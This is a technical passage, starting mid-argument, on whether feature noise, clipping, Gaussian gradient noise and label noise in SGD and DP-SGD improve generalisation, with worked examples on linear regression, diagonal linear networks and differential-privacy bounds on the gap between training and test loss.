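The added term is a ridge penalty. Setting the gradient H(w − w⋆) + Dw to zero gives the new optimum:

w = (H + D)⁻¹H w⋆

For D = qI the matrix equals H(H + D)⁻¹, and it multiplies the weight along direction i by λ_i/(λ_i + q), the shrinkage found earlier for fixed-step rounding. The permanent cost is

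½ w⋆ᵀ D(H + D)⁻¹H(H + D)⁻¹D w⋆

which, apart from the ½, is the first part of the approximation error in the bound of Zhang and colleagues.

Shrinkage helps if it removes more variance than it adds bias. For Gaussian data, a long one-pass run and small q, feature noise changes the excess risk of the averaged iterate by about

(q²/2) Σ w⋆_i²/λ_i − (q/2K) [σ² Σ 1/λ_i − d‖w⋆‖²]

The first term is the bias. The bracket is the variance saved by shrinking, minus the variance that the feature noise adds. A little feature noise helps if the labels are noisy enough relative to the true weights, but the useful amount falls as 1/K. In the running example with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, true weights of 1, σ² = 1 and 100,000 steps, the break-even point is q ≈ 0.00001. The best q is about half that and lowers the excess risk by only 0.01%. Rounding at q = 0.01 is too coarse to help, since it is about 1,000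 times the break-even value.

The potential gain is much larger when examples are scarce. With 90 uncorrelated features of variance 1, 100 examples and σ² = 1, ordinary least squares has an expected excess risk of 5. If the true weights have length 1, predicting zero for every example has an excess risk of only 0.5. Adding enough fresh noise to the features on each pass, with small steps, would shrink the weights towards zero and cut the excess risk about tenfold.

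Even then, adding noise is an inefficient way to shrink the weights. If SGD draws a fresh δ at each use, feature noise is equivalent to the explicit penalty ½wᵀDw plus noise that averages to zero. By the argument above, the explicit penalty alone does at least as well at the same settings.

### Clipping can outweigh the privacy noise

Clipping changes the expected path of the weights, so DP-SGD can beat ordinary SGD when some labels are badly wrong. In the earlier example, 10% of labels are off by 3 and residuals are clipped at 0.3. With 100 uncorrelated features of variance 1, DP-SGD has less gradient noise than ordinary SGD at equal descent once the batch exceeds about 50 examples. This comparison applies late in a single pass, at ρ = 1 under the replacement convention.

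At a batch size of 200, the noise variance per coordinate is about 0.0046 for ordinary SGD and 0.0012 for DP-SGD. Clipping without privacy noise would reduce the variance to 0.0001, so the gain comes entirely from clipping, and the Gaussian noise cancels about a quarter of it. Marshall and colleagues proved that there is no such gain with Gaussian label noise.

### Small batches under Gaussian noise

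In the experiments from *TAN Without a Burn* described earlier, small batches did better than large ones on ImageNet even when the Gaussian noise in the averaged gradient was the same. Clipping was one possible cause, so Sander, Sylvestre and Durmus (2024) tested the effect without clipping in *Implicit Bias in Noisy-SGD*.

They trained an image network with 25 million parameters on ImageNet for 72,000 steps, at a constant step size of 0.5 and without momentum. Every noisy run added Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.0006 to each coordinate of the averaged gradient, four times the level in the earlier private runs. The noise vector therefore had a length of about 3. At a batch size of 128, this exceeded the length of the gradient throughout training, but small batches still did better than large ones.

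This is good evidence that the effect doesn't require clipping, and that sampling noise still matters under much larger Gaussian noise. It doesn't test whether the Gaussian noise helps, because the comparison holds that noise fixed and varies the batch size. The number of passes over the data also varies, from about 8 at a batch size of 128 to nearly 1,000 at 16,384 (72,000 steps on 1.2 million images). Since Vyas and colleagues found that small batches do better only when data repeat, the result might not hold for a single pass.

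Sander and colleagues model SGD on least squares as a diffusion. If there are more examples than parameters, the weights settle into a Gaussian distribution centred on the least-squares solution. In the notation used here, isotropic noise adds a variance of ηs²/(2λ) along a direction with eigenvalue λ, which matches the result from the recursion for the last iterate. The published formula gives half this variance, but the equation it is derived from gives the full value. The noise widens the distribution without moving its centre, so it makes predictions worse on average.

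With more parameters than examples, infinitely many weight vectors fit the training data exactly. Starting from zero, gradient descent and SGD converge to the shortest of them, because every update is a linear combination of training feature vectors. Isotropic noise also moves the weights in directions orthogonal to every training example, where no gradient corrects them, so under constant noise the weights do not converge.

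Sander and colleagues therefore let the noise shrink with the training error. They prove that the expected squared distance between the weights of the noisy and ordinary runs is at most proportional to the product of d, the step size, the noise variance and the training loss accumulated over the run. If this product is small, the noisy run ends near the ordinary solution. The bound doesn't show that the noisy run ends at a better solution, and the no-benefit argument rules out an improvement on average.

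### Models that turn noise into a preference

A diagonal linear network predicts ⟨β, x⟩, as a linear model does, but has two trained parameters per feature, u_i and v_i, with β_i = u_i² − v_i². The loss is therefore not quadratic in the trained parameters, and the gradient for each parameter is proportional to the parameter itself, as is the gradient noise from the labels or the choice of batch.

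Noise proportional to a parameter's size favours small parameters. Suppose that each step multiplies a parameter by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. Its average does not change, but one step up and one step down together multiply it by 0.99, so after 1,000 steps its typical value is less than 1% of where it started. Fitting the data keeps restoring the useful parameters while the others shrink towards zero, which leaves a sparse solution.

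*Shape Matters* (HaoChen, Lee and colleagues, 2020) analyses a model with weights β_i = v_i², in which only r of the true weights are non-zero and there are far fewer examples than features. It proves that SGD with random errors added to the labels recovers the true weights from about r² examples, up to logarithmic factors, even from a large starting point. Isotropic Gaussian noise is equally strong at every parameter value, so unlike label noise, it doesn't favour parameters where the noise is weaker. The paper shows that when all true weights are zero and there are at most a third as many examples as features, the diffusion with Gaussian noise never settles into a stable distribution.

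They saw a similar contrast in a deep network on CIFAR-100. Adding label noise to large-batch training reduced the error by around 15 percentage points and matched small-batch training, while the best level of Gaussian noise reduced it by around 2 points. They note that the effect would not appear in ordinary linear regression, where label noise only adds variance.

*Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, 2021) relates the solution that training finds to the size α of the starting parameters. Gradient descent finds nearly the sparsest solution when α is small, and nearly the one with the smallest Euclidean norm when α is large. SGD behaves like gradient descent from a smaller α. Adding label noise for the first 1,000 steps slowed training but made the final solution sparser.

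Sander and colleagues extend this result to added Gaussian noise. In their model, the effective starting size is

α × exp(−2η(h_i + σ_g²) × accumulated training loss)

where h_i is the mean square of feature i and σ_g sets the level of the added noise. With h_i = 1 and σ_g = 0.5, the noise makes the exponent 25% larger for the same accumulated loss, so a tenfold reduction in α would become about eighteenfold. However, the noise also pushes the weights away from the solution that this smaller α would give. The theory bounds that displacement but does not settle which effect is larger.

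In simulations with 40 examples, 100 features and five non-zero true weights, the smaller α mattered more. SGD came closer to the true weights than gradient descent did, and SGD with added noise came closest.

This does not show that privacy noise helps. The added noise in the model is proportional to each parameter and vanishes as the training loss goes to zero, whereas DP-SGD adds isotropic noise whose size depends on neither. Sander and colleagues acknowledge that vanishing noise would give no meaningful privacy guarantee, and that constant noise would make the process diverge. HaoChen and colleagues' negative result for isotropic noise is therefore the closer match to DP-SGD. A preference for sparse weights also helps only if the true weights are sparse, and in that case directly penalising the sum of the weights' absolute values needs only about r examples.

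### A network that private training improves

Isotropic noise can help in a fully non-linear model. In *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) constructed a classification task for a two-layer convolutional network. Each input has one patch containing a fixed pattern, whose sign gives the label, and another containing random noise. When the pattern is weak, ordinary gradient descent memorises the noise patches. Its training loss approaches zero, but its test loss stays above 0.1 throughout the period analysed, so early stopping wouldn't help. Under an extra condition on the starting weights, it eventually misclassifies at least 11% of new inputs.

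Gradient descent with Gaussian noise and early stopping learns the pattern instead and generalises well. This requires the noise patch to be longer than the pattern by a factor between about n^(1/q) and √n, ignoring constants and logarithms, where n is the number of examples and q ≥ 3 is the power in the network's activation function. With a million examples and q = 3, the factor is roughly between 100 and 1,000. Shi and colleagues chose the task to show that such cases exist, and say the conditions are not meant to guide practice.

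### A small gap is not a low error

"Generalisation" can also mean the gap between training and test error, and privacy does limit that. Suppose that an algorithm satisfies ε-differential privacy with δ = 0. Take a fresh example and swap it into the training set. The probability of any resulting model changes by a factor of at most e^ε, and the fresh example is now a training example like any other. For any non-negative loss, it follows that

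expected test loss ≤ e^ε × expected training loss

At ε = 0.1, the expected test loss is at most 10.5% higher than the expected training loss. But an algorithm that ignores the data and always outputs the same weights is perfectly private and has no expected gap between the two losses, even though its predictions may be useless.

In linear regression, noise can satisfy this inequality without narrowing the gap between training and test loss. With 100 uncorrelated features of variance 1, 10,000 examples and σ² = 1, least squares has an expected training loss of 0.495 and an expected test loss of 0.505. Adding independent noise of variance 0.1 to each trained weight raises both expected losses by 5, leaving the gap at 0.01. Their ratio moves closer to 1 only because both are about eleven times as high.

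More general bounds use max-information, which measures how much more likely a combination of model and dataset is than it would be if the model had come from a separate dataset. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proved in 2015 that ε-differential privacy keeps this quantity below about nε²/2, plus a term that grows as √n. Lampert, Cairney-Leeming and Zakerinia (2026), in *From Privacy to Generalization*, reduce the main term to nε²/8 and extend the result to (ε, δ) and Rényi privacy. For losses between 0 and 1 and large n, their generalisation bound then limits the gap to about ε/4, compared with ε/2 from the older result. (Squared loss has no upper limit, so these bounds do not cover linear regression directly.)

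At a fixed ε, this limit does not tend to zero as the dataset grows. Lampert and colleagues conclude from this analysis that stronger privacy does more than extra data to guarantee a small gap. However, the actual gap in ordinary least squares shrinks roughly as d/n even without privacy.

Their experiments show that the gap between training and test error can be small even when the error is high. A network with 13 million parameters, trained with DP-SGD on CIFAR-10, had a training error of 78%, and the bound guaranteed a test error of at most 85%. Random guessing among the ten classes would give an error of 90%.

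Settings that tighten the bound for DP-SGD can also reduce accuracy. For one pass at a fixed noise multiplier, the bound is tightest at batch size 1, where the privacy noise harms the predictor most.
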